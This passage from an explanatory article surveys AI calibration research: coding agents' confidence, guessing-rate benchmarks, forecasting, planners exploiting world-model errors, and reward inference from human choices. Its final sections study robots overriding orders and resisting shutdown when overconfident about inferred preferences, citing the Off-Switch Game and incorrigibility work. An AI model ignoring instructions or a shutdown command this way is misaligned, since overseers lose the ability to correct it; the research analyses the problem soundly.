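The agents' estimates fell as they worked. By the 75% mark, GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident by only 12 points and Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10. But on average, the agents' confidence on tasks they went on to solve stayed within about 5 points of their confidence on tasks they went on to fail, which suggests that the drop didn't come from noticing signs of trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it solved, by 46 points, than on tasks it failed, by 38. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception,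 because its AUROC rose from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.64, though it remained overconfident by 45 points.

Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly help the models predict success. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know an exact name inside the Chromium browser. Its estimate rose to 82% after it saw a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The differences in AUROC are too small to establish a general effect. Each has a wide margin of error, and if seeing the patch made no difference, all three would still point in the same direction a quarter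 of the time by chance.

The agents did not consistently favour their own work. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Asking several models would not have helped much, because before starting work all three gave estimates on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

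The study covers only coding tasks, and recent models often solve much longer ones. Their higher success rates could reduce the gap even if their confidence stayed the same. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut, who found that every model they tested on coding tasks was overconfident.

### Looking for bugs, or just lowering the numbers

Asking each model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. ECE for estimates made after the work fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary review gave a patch that added a search field to a list an 85% chance of success. The review that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews that looked for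 bugs cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones.

Lowering all of an overconfident agent's estimates would improve its calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues compared the reductions for patches that worked and patches that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the prompt lowered its estimates without helping it tell the two apart. The reductions were 5 and 18 points for Gemini, and 8 and 16 for Claude. The prompt may have helped these two models find real faults, but chance could also explain the differences (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

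If the prompt only shifts the numbers, a formula can do the same job more cheaply. *Platt scaling* replaces each estimate s with

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are two numbers chosen to fit a record of past estimates and outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding prompt achieved.

The 0.01 probably exaggerates the benefit. Kaddour and colleagues don't describe testing the formula on separate tasks, and the usual fitting method makes the average adjusted estimate equal the actual success rate on the tasks used for fitting. Platt scaling also keeps the estimates in the same order when a is positive, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Since the original estimates carried so little information, the adjusted ones must mostly lie close to 35%. A user would learn how often the agent succeeds, but not much about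 which patches to trust.

A single confidence estimate can also combine two kinds of doubt. An agent asked to buy "a shirt" may be unsure because there are many similar shirts, or because the user hasn't mentioned a size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models, including GPT-5.1, report the two separately on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately unclear. On the household tasks, agents that did this scored 73% higher than agents that gave one confidence number, on a measure combining how many unclear requests they caught and how often their questions were justified.

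### Why a guessing rate is not a calibration score

For models released in late 2026, a widely quoted measure of self-knowledge is the "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that compares AI models. Its rate is really a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

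The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026), both at maximum effort.

The rate uses no stated probabilities. It depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers, which is separate from whether its confidence is accurate. A high rate therefore doesn't show that a model is overconfident, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* drew that conclusion when the test first appeared.

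A model's guessing rate can change with its threshold for answering, even when its beliefs and their calibration stay the same. For example, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100% gets half the questions right if it answers all of them, and its guessing rate is 100% because it never declines. If it answers only when it is more than 50% confident, it gets 37.5% of all questions right and 12.5% wrong, and declines the rest, so its guessing rate is 12.5/62.5, or 20%. With a threshold of 90%, the rate is below 1%.

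A model can also have a low guessing rate and still be severely overconfident. Suppose it answers 30 questions out of 100, is 90% confident in each answer, and gets only ten right. Its guessing rate is 20/90, or 22%, but its confidence is 57 points above its 33% accuracy on the questions it answered.

The guessing rate also excludes the questions a model gets right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, and a net score of 46 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It must therefore have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. That makes its guessing rate about 69%, even though three-quarters of the answers it gave were right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its guessing rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon knew fewer of the answers than Fable but was much better at declining when it didn't know.

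A wrong answer lowers the net score as much as a right one raises it, which gives a model a reason to decline some questions. Answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, according to the formula of Kalai and colleagues. A model therefore needs some ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't to get a good net score, but it can also raise its score by knowing more.

Guessing rates have fallen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a question incorrectly than correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, then the most accurate, got 53% right with a guessing rate of 88%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. So developers can change how often a model declines to answer without much changing what it knows.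 In October 2026, the firm introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons over time need some care.

Testing the calibration of these newer models would need a probability for each answer, like those Michael and colleagues collected. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' public reports are little help with this.

### Forecasts of world events

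Forecasting tests collect probabilities, but for events in the world rather than the forecaster's own success. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The most accurate system came from the company Cassi AI, followed closely by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

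If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, it would do so 14 to 16% of the time. These results are compatible with either equal accuracy or a modest difference. They also concern whole systems, which may differ greatly from a single model answering alone. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Accuracy depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so the ranking doesn't show whether the systems' probabilities are as well calibrated as the superforecasters'.

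ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated series such as share prices, and AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May 2026. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events, and they often require judgement about something new. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions too, which no identified system had done before.

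Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast* (July 2026), is that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. In a large randomised trial, teams outperformed individuals. The company has a commercial interest, but its main objection is sound because the AI systems forecast later events than the humans did. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment, and the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

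Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. In earlier ForecastBench results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated even if it has no judgement of its own. Similarly, the forecasters in Foster and Vohra's theorems pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. The company cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system performed about as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based forecasts.

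According to the company, superforecasters did better in that test before the September 2025 rate cut because they stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90%. But a single event can't show which forecaster was better calibrated. Being right at 100% instead of 90% reduces surprise by only 0.15 bits, and being wrong at 100% would have made it infinite. Better evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose professional forecasters had beaten language models in every quarterly competition, though only on short-term questions.

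The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap. Good Judgment wants a different contest, in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

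## Where do learned world models go wrong, and why do planners find the errors?

A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions. A planner uses it to compare possible plans, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. Errors in a world model can do more harm than errors in an ordinary forecast, because the planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates.

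Some agents have an explicit world model, such as a network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and a motor command. Others learn only which action to take in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even these agents must contain a world model if they are good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

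The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal with up to n steps, such as "reach the lift, then the roof". Whatever the goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

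√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer does this by offering the agent two ways to succeed. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent first turns left or right, then presses the button 20 times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, the chance of at most five openings is 42% and the chance of at most six is 61%. A perfect agent therefore turns right when k is five and left when k is six. The observer sees the agent switch at six out of 20 and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time.

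The bound allows large relative errors about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the estimate for a 30% event is within 7 percentage points of the truth. For a 1% event it is within 1.5 points, which doesn't rule out an estimate of zero. An agent can therefore be very competent and still have learned nothing about a rare accident. The theorem also applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues goals only for the very next step, its choices need not contain any information about these probabilities.

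Real agents fail completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed this way in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. The agent needs to know the door's probability only to choose its first move. After that, it can act at random until it has pressed the button often enough. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred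 to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the hidden world.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Its method recovers the true probabilities, which the agent must have captured to succeed, rather than the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that the same method would recover an agent's own model, right or wrong, if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model.

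### How errors compound

To predict the result of a long plan, a world model has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is right about 60% of the time (0.99^50), and a 200-step prediction about 13% of the time. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, the 50-step prediction would be right about 95% of the time.

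Errors can compound over a plan without making an agent overconfident, as long as the agent multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% probability, the whole plan has a probability of about 60%. The agent becomes overconfident if its planner treats the most likely outcome of each step as certain. It can also become overconfident because one wrong prediction may describe a situation unlike anything in the training data, where the next prediction is less reliable than usual.

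The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. If the model is always wrong in 1% of situations and always right in the rest, 99% of its 50-step predictions can be right. Many planners limit the effect of prediction errors by carrying out only the first part of a plan, observing the result and planning again.

### Why planners choose overrated plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth nothing. Its model estimates each plan's value with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking plan will appear to be worth 2.5, or 3.9 if there are 10,000 plans. Someone who checked a random sample of plans would find no bias, because the errors average zero. But the planner selects the plan with the largest error, so it overestimates that plan's value.

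James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) derives a version for planners. With N candidate plans and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N) if the plans' true values differ little. This approximation is too high for small N, giving 3.0σ instead of 2.5σ for 100 plans. An error that affects all the plans equally doesn't change which one the planner chooses.

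Comparing plans is still worthwhile when their true values differ. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth 3.5 on average and is actually worth 1.8, while a plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. A planner that accounted for the size of the errors would halve every estimate, which would make its estimate for the chosen plan right on average.

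This correction fails if the planner has no information about which estimates are unreliable. Suppose 90 familiar plans are each worth 1 and the model's estimates of them are exact, while ten unfamiliar plans are worth nothing and the model's estimates of them have errors with standard deviation 2. At least one of the ten will have a higher estimate than all the familiar plans 97% of the time. With only one unfamiliar plan, this would happen 31% of the time, so searching more widely makes the planner more likely to choose a worthless plan.

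*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are enough ways of acting to choose from. It also defines a weaker form of exploitation, which planners can avoid if they don't look too far ahead.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they use different plans from the ones a planner considers. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), planners for simulated robots scored plans with networks trained on preferences, and searching harder lowered the true reward on every task except one. One network, for a drawer task, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the proposals' true values. Another, for a hopping robot, did better on the planner's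 proposals, with a correlation of 0.66, than on the labelled data, where the correlation was 0.08.

Planners can also overestimate reward for reasons other than exploiting the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward planners predicted for the plans they carried out with the reward they received. Every planner overestimated by about 2 when planning 10 steps ahead and by about 2.5 when planning 30 steps ahead. The paper attributes this to a component trained to estimate the high end of possible rewards instead of the average. It found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model's errors more than one using sampling alone, though gradients might seem to help a planner find those errors.

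### A robot arm and its imaginary grasps

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, August 2026) describes a clear case of a planner exploiting its model. The planner, RP1, is a network trained entirely inside a fixed world model to revise a plan repeatedly so that its predicted result improves. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a target. Sommer and Schilling examined the failures and found that one world model predicted that the arm would pick up the cube even when its grasp missed. A better search method could not have fixed this, because the model predicted that these plans would succeed.

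They therefore recorded 3,600 attempts by the planner, mixed these with an equal amount of the original expert data, and retrained the world model and then the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task, so the change in failures is more informative. Failures fell by about a third with the first model and by more than half with the second.

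The second model needed two rounds of this process. On separate tasks used to choose between versions, it scored 83% after one round and 90% after two. A second round did not help the first model. Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it, and that they can't yet predict when it will return.

### Errors that change the decision

Two world models with the same average error can produce very different plans. Wang, Fan and Huang (September 2026) showed this in *Not All Errors Matter* with a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe irrelevant details such as a colour and moving distractors.

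In one experiment, researchers added noise to different numbers in perfect predictions. When only the irrelevant numbers were noisy, the planner succeeded 97% of the time, the same as with perfect predictions. When most of the noise was on the relevant numbers, it succeeded 37% of the time, although the two models' total errors were within 1% of each other. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. When the planner looked further ahead, relevant errors did more harm, but irrelevant ones did not.

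These results are partly built into the experiment. The planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others cannot affect its choices. In addition, 48 of the 55 models had artificial noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained networks. A network trained to predict only the relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error of all but succeeded just 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted from the situations in its training data.

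Another trained network failed because it mispredicted one event, the agent picking up the key. Its training data came from random moves, which rarely led to that event. When the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "has the key", although the true value was 1. The planner treats any value below 0.5 as not having the key, so it classed every plan that went through the door as impossible, and the agent never reached the goal. This misprediction barely affected the network's average error.

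Which errors matter also depends on the task. When Wang, Fan and Huang added a second goal and let the colour determine which goal was safe, the success rate of a model with noise on the colour fell from 97% to 82%. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) supports the general conclusion for models that predict from images, where improvements in planning were more closely tied to a decision-based measure than to prediction error.

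A planner can fail even with an accurate model if it scores the predicted outcomes badly. Many planners score outcomes by how close they are to the goal in the model's internal representation. Sommer and Schilling prove that two models can both predict perfectly yet differ in which of two goals is closer. They also tested a standard planner on a task with two rooms joined by a doorway, where a point just across the wall can be many steps away. The planner reached distant goals 13% of the time when it used internal distance and 73% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. With a second world model, the same change made little difference.

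### Uncertainty and danger

One safeguard is to make the planner avoid plans when its model is uncertain about the result. This works only if the model's uncertainty predicts the errors that matter, and two studies from mid-2026 seem to disagree about whether it does.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on videos of 200 simulated tasks, from arcade games to robot arms. They identified three kinds of hallucination: the model could redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one it had seen in training, ignore the agent's actions, or predict impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play in Pong. These errors were most common in situations that were rare in the training data.

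Three signals from the model itself also predicted the errors: how much a predicted image changed when the model decoded it and encoded it again, how unstable a prediction was while the model was generating it, and how much predictions varied between random seeds. On 9,000 held-out clips from the training tasks, each signal had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with how well the model predicted what happened next.

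*Learning from World Feedback* (Zhaohui Wang, July 2026) reported much worse results for penalising uncertainty. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with lidar, a sensor that measures distances. Its planner compared 50 routes at a time. Wang measured uncertainty by how much three separately trained world models disagreed about a route, and penalised the routes with the most disagreement. The alternatives were to penalise routes that passed close to obstacles, had a short time to collision, or were classed as dangerous by a small network trained on past collisions.

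| Penalty | Collisions, weak penalty | Collisions, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 16% | 14% |
| Short time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Closeness to obstacles | 4% | 1% |

The robot collided in 26% of runs without any penalty and 34% with the uncertainty penalty. With 200 runs per setting, chance could explain much of this increase, so the evidence that the uncertainty penalty failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The distance penalty's success is unsurprising, since a collision occurs when the distance reaches zero. Even with that penalty, the planner relied on its world model to predict the distances along each route.

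The two studies are compatible because Hansen and Wang tested whether uncertainty predicts errors in the model's predictions, while Zhaohui Wang tested whether it predicts collisions. Uncertainty can be low when a model predicts that a robot will hit a wall, and higher when it predicts the robot's exact movement through open space. In the robot experiment, disagreement between the models had a correlation of only 0.11 with collisions, so the penalty steered the robot towards predictable routes that were not necessarily safe. Zhaohui Wang limits the claim to settings with hidden information and hard constraints, and says that uncertainty penalties work better in smooth, fully visible ones.

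### A certificate for trusting a plan

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, offer a more direct test of whether to trust a decision, published in November 2026. It considers the model's errors together with how well the training data cover the actions under comparison. For each alternative action b, they calculate

certificate = predicted gain over b − model error × support gap

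The model error is the typical size of the model's mistakes about how good outcomes are, estimated from held-out data. The support gap is large when the data contain few examples of the chosen action or of the alternative. If the planner always takes one action, and the data contain that action in a share p of cases and the alternative in a share q, the gap is √(1/p + 1/q).

Suppose the model predicts that an action is better than an alternative by 0.3, and its typical error is 0.05. If each action makes up half the data, the support gap is 2 and the certificate is 0.3 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. If the chosen action makes up only 1% of the data, the gap is about 10 and the certificate is about 0.3 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.2, so model error could account for the whole predicted gain. The planner accepts a decision if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data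 cover well enough. The test cannot show that a decision is better than an action missing from the data.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks across a table. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse a decision is than the best available action, on a scale where a random action scores 1. The certificate accepted 22% of decisions, and these had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they instead accepted the same share of decisions by a standard measure of image quality, the accepted decisions had a higher regret (0.49) than the rest (0.26), so more realistic video did not mean better decisions.

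The certificate also helps explain when more search is useful. With a moderate number of examples of the necessary actions, comparing 128 actions instead of 16 cut regret by more than half for one version of the world model. With very few examples, the standard model's regret rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Extra search helps when the model ranks good actions above bad ones. Otherwise, it mostly exposes the planner to more of the model's errors.

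Kim and colleagues also tried a planner that used ten world models and scored each action by a low estimate of its value. This suits planning better than Zhaohui Wang's penalty because it depends on uncertainty about how good the outcome will be rather than about every detail of what will happen. It did no harm but had little effect. Averaged over four sets of tasks, regret with moderate data was 0.236, compared with 0.257 for a single standard model, and there was almost no difference when data were plentiful. The full method, which uses the certificate to decide when to retrain the model, search more or collect data, reduced regret to 0.178 with moderate data.

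### Which new data correct the errors

If the underlying problem is missing data, the remedy is to collect more, but the choice of data matters. Kim and colleagues started with a world model that was trained on very few useful examples and had a regret of 0.73. They then gave it 300 new clips of the block-pushing task, chosen in different ways.

| How the researchers chose the clips | Regret afterwards |
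|---|---|
| Actions missing from the data | 0.29 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranked best | 0.34 |
| The action the model was most uncertain about | 0.38 |
| More data from the original source | 0.38 |

Hansen and Wang used uncertainty more successfully. They adapted their model to ten new tasks using 50 recordings per task. Without new data, the model's planning score was 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.325 when they collected recordings where one of their signals predicted hallucination, and to 0.362 with recordings of experts or of people playing. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

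Uncertainty may have been less useful to Kim and colleagues because their model had seen almost no examples of the actions it needed, and a model can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. Hansen and Wang's signals could benefit from training on 200 related tasks. But in both experiments, other sources of data were better than the model's own uncertainty.

Hansen and Wang's results also show that better predictions don't always lead to better plans. Training on recordings of random actions made the model's predictions of the new tasks far more accurate, but its planning score was 0.228, lower than with no new data. Random actions rarely reach the situations that matter for completing a task.

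A planner's own failures are a good source of data for correcting overestimates, because acting on an overestimate produces a worse result than the model predicted. This is how the robot arm's imaginary grasps were discovered. Underestimates are harder to correct this way. When the model didn't register that the agent had the key, the planner had no reason to head for the door, so its own attempts would have provided little evidence that the door could open. The planner needs data from actions that its current model gives it no reason to take, as does the commuter who never tries the bridge.

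## What happens when an agent has a wrong model of the people it learns from?

Many agents have to model people as well as their physical surroundings. An agent can't observe what someone wants, so it infers this from their choices, instructions or approval, using a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the agent can become certain of a preference the person doesn't have and start overriding their instructions.

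### From choices to preferences

Most methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they make mistakes, but costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

probability of choosing option c = e^(value of c / β) / the sum of e^(value / β) over every option the person could have chosen

β measures the noise in the person's choices. When it is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very large, they pick at random. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the person's preferences, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

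For example, suppose a robot knows that its owner values either coffee or tea more than the other by 1, and assumes that β is 1. It therefore expects her to order her preferred drink 73% of the time, and each order multiplies the odds in favour of that drink by about 2.7. After four orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds are 20 to 1 that she prefers coffee. If she orders tea next, the odds fall only to about 7 to 1, so a robot that serves whatever she probably prefers will still bring coffee.

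### When disobedience helps and when it doesn't

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that if the robot's model is right, this policy does at least as well on average as obeying every order. In the long run the robot almost always serves the right drink, while an obedient robot does so only 73% of the time. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

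Now suppose the owner never makes mistakes. She wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, and 73% of her orders come in the morning, but none of the robot's hypotheses about her preferences take the time of day into account. It becomes certain that she prefers coffee and treats every order for tea as a mistake. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it expects 73% of her orders to be for coffee and they are. Yet it brings her coffee even when she orders tea, so it brings the wrong drink 27% of the time, while an obedient robot would always bring the right one.

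Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where a person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that were missing some features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with fewer features has fewer ways to explain an order as sensible, so more orders look like mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

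A wrong value of β can also make a robot too disobedient. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 10 to 1 that its owner prefers coffee. If it assumes that β is 1, it will conclude that she prefers tea after three orders for tea. If it assumes that β is 2, it needs five, because it treats each order as weaker evidence. But Milli and colleagues prove that a robot avoids this error if it ignores its starting beliefs and picks the preferences that make the orders most likely. Doubling the assumed β then doubles the estimated strength of every preference, but the same option still ranks highest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact, and adds that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, what the agent learns works in new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour.

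### Orders that no preference explains

A robot can sometimes notice that its model of a person's preferences is missing a feature. Suppose its owner chooses from ten dishes and the robot assumes she cares only about price. If she likes low prices, the cheapest dish is best, and if she likes high prices, the most expensive is. No preference about price makes any of the other eight the best choice, so an order for one of them suggests that the robot's hypothesis class is missing something.

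Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if it had received only that order. A robot that picks the most likely preferences should nearly always find that it would have, because it can choose preferences that fit the single order. If it finds too often that it would have disobeyed, it obeys every later order. In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

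The test wouldn't help the robot that serves drinks, because a liking for tea fully explains any single order for tea. The error shows up only when the robot compares mornings with afternoons, which requires a more general test of misfit.

### Overconfidence and the off switch

The risk is greater when the order is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off. In a simple version, the robot gives a probability p that its plan is worth +1 and 1 − p that it is worth −1. The person can veto the plan, but judges it wrongly with probability e. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 2p − 1, and deferring to the person has an expected value of p − e. Deferring is therefore better only if

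e < 1 − p

so the person must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan will defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure will ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time, even if its plans really succeed only 60% of the time.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) says that an agent's deference depends on the agent having calibrated uncertainty about the goal and on the person being sufficiently rational. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases where a programmer's error in specifying the set of possible goals removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants would restore some deference, but *The Off-Switch Game* shows that this reduces performance.

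### Options the person never saw

An agent using the noisy-rationality formula also needs a list of what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, has dull packaging and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

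Suppose a shopper values the cheap pack by 2 more than the flashy one but sees only the flashy one, while the robot assumes she sees both. The robot starts with even odds between her true preference and the opposite one. With β at 1, each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy pack by 7.4, so after three trips they are about 400 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference. If the robot had known that she saw only one pack, it would have learned nothing from the purchases, because she would have bought that pack either way. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option she does have, is easier to catch, because if she buys something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can tell at once that the list is wrong.

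Freedman and colleagues also simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava, while a robot inferred their preferences from a wrong list of possible routes. Typically the wrong list did no harm, but a few cases were disastrous. In one, the person's only options are two long routes through lava, and she takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list includes the worse route, the robot can tell that she avoided some lava. If the list contains only shorter and safer alternatives, she seems to have chosen the worst route, so the robot concludes that she likes lava and long journeys. Average regret, measured against a robot with the right list, was 2.06 when the person's options and the robot's list each contained routes missing from the other and only the robot's list included the best route. It was 0.23 when the robot's list also contained everything the person could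 choose.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should therefore assume a large set of options. This helps in the lava example but not in the peanut example, where the robot went wrong by assuming too many options. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's list had one extra route, which avoided the lava, and that alone made its inference badly wrong.

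### How much a small error matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so reward inference is useful only if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results that seem to conflict.

The first applies to any task with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in KL divergence, but whose preferences are very different from what the agent infers. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The agent sees one choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But perhaps people with θ close to 0 have a quirk that makes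 them greatly overvalue numbers extremely close to 1. The choice would then be strong evidence that θ is close to 0. If the quirk affects a narrow enough range of numbers, it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, so the KL divergence is tiny.

The second result limits the damage:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of the assumed model from the person's behaviour

The bound requires the log probability of each choice to have a single peak as θ varies, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. With plenty of data, the agent settles on the best-fitting θ. The divergence there can't be below zero, so it is lower than the divergence at the true θ by at most the latter's full value. The curvature means that the divergence at a distance d from the best-fitting θ is higher by at least cd²/2. The true θ can therefore be far from the estimate only if the assumed model's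 divergence at the true θ is large. If c is 1 and that divergence is 0.02, the estimate is off by at most 0.2. Because the bound is on the squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the possible error in θ.

The results are compatible because the first depends on a quirk chosen to match data the agent has already seen. Someone with this quirk would hardly ever pick a number in such a narrow range, so the error nearly disappears when Hong and colleagues average over the data the person would actually produce. The condition on curvature also excludes sudden spikes of this kind, but it can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the log probability has two peaks.

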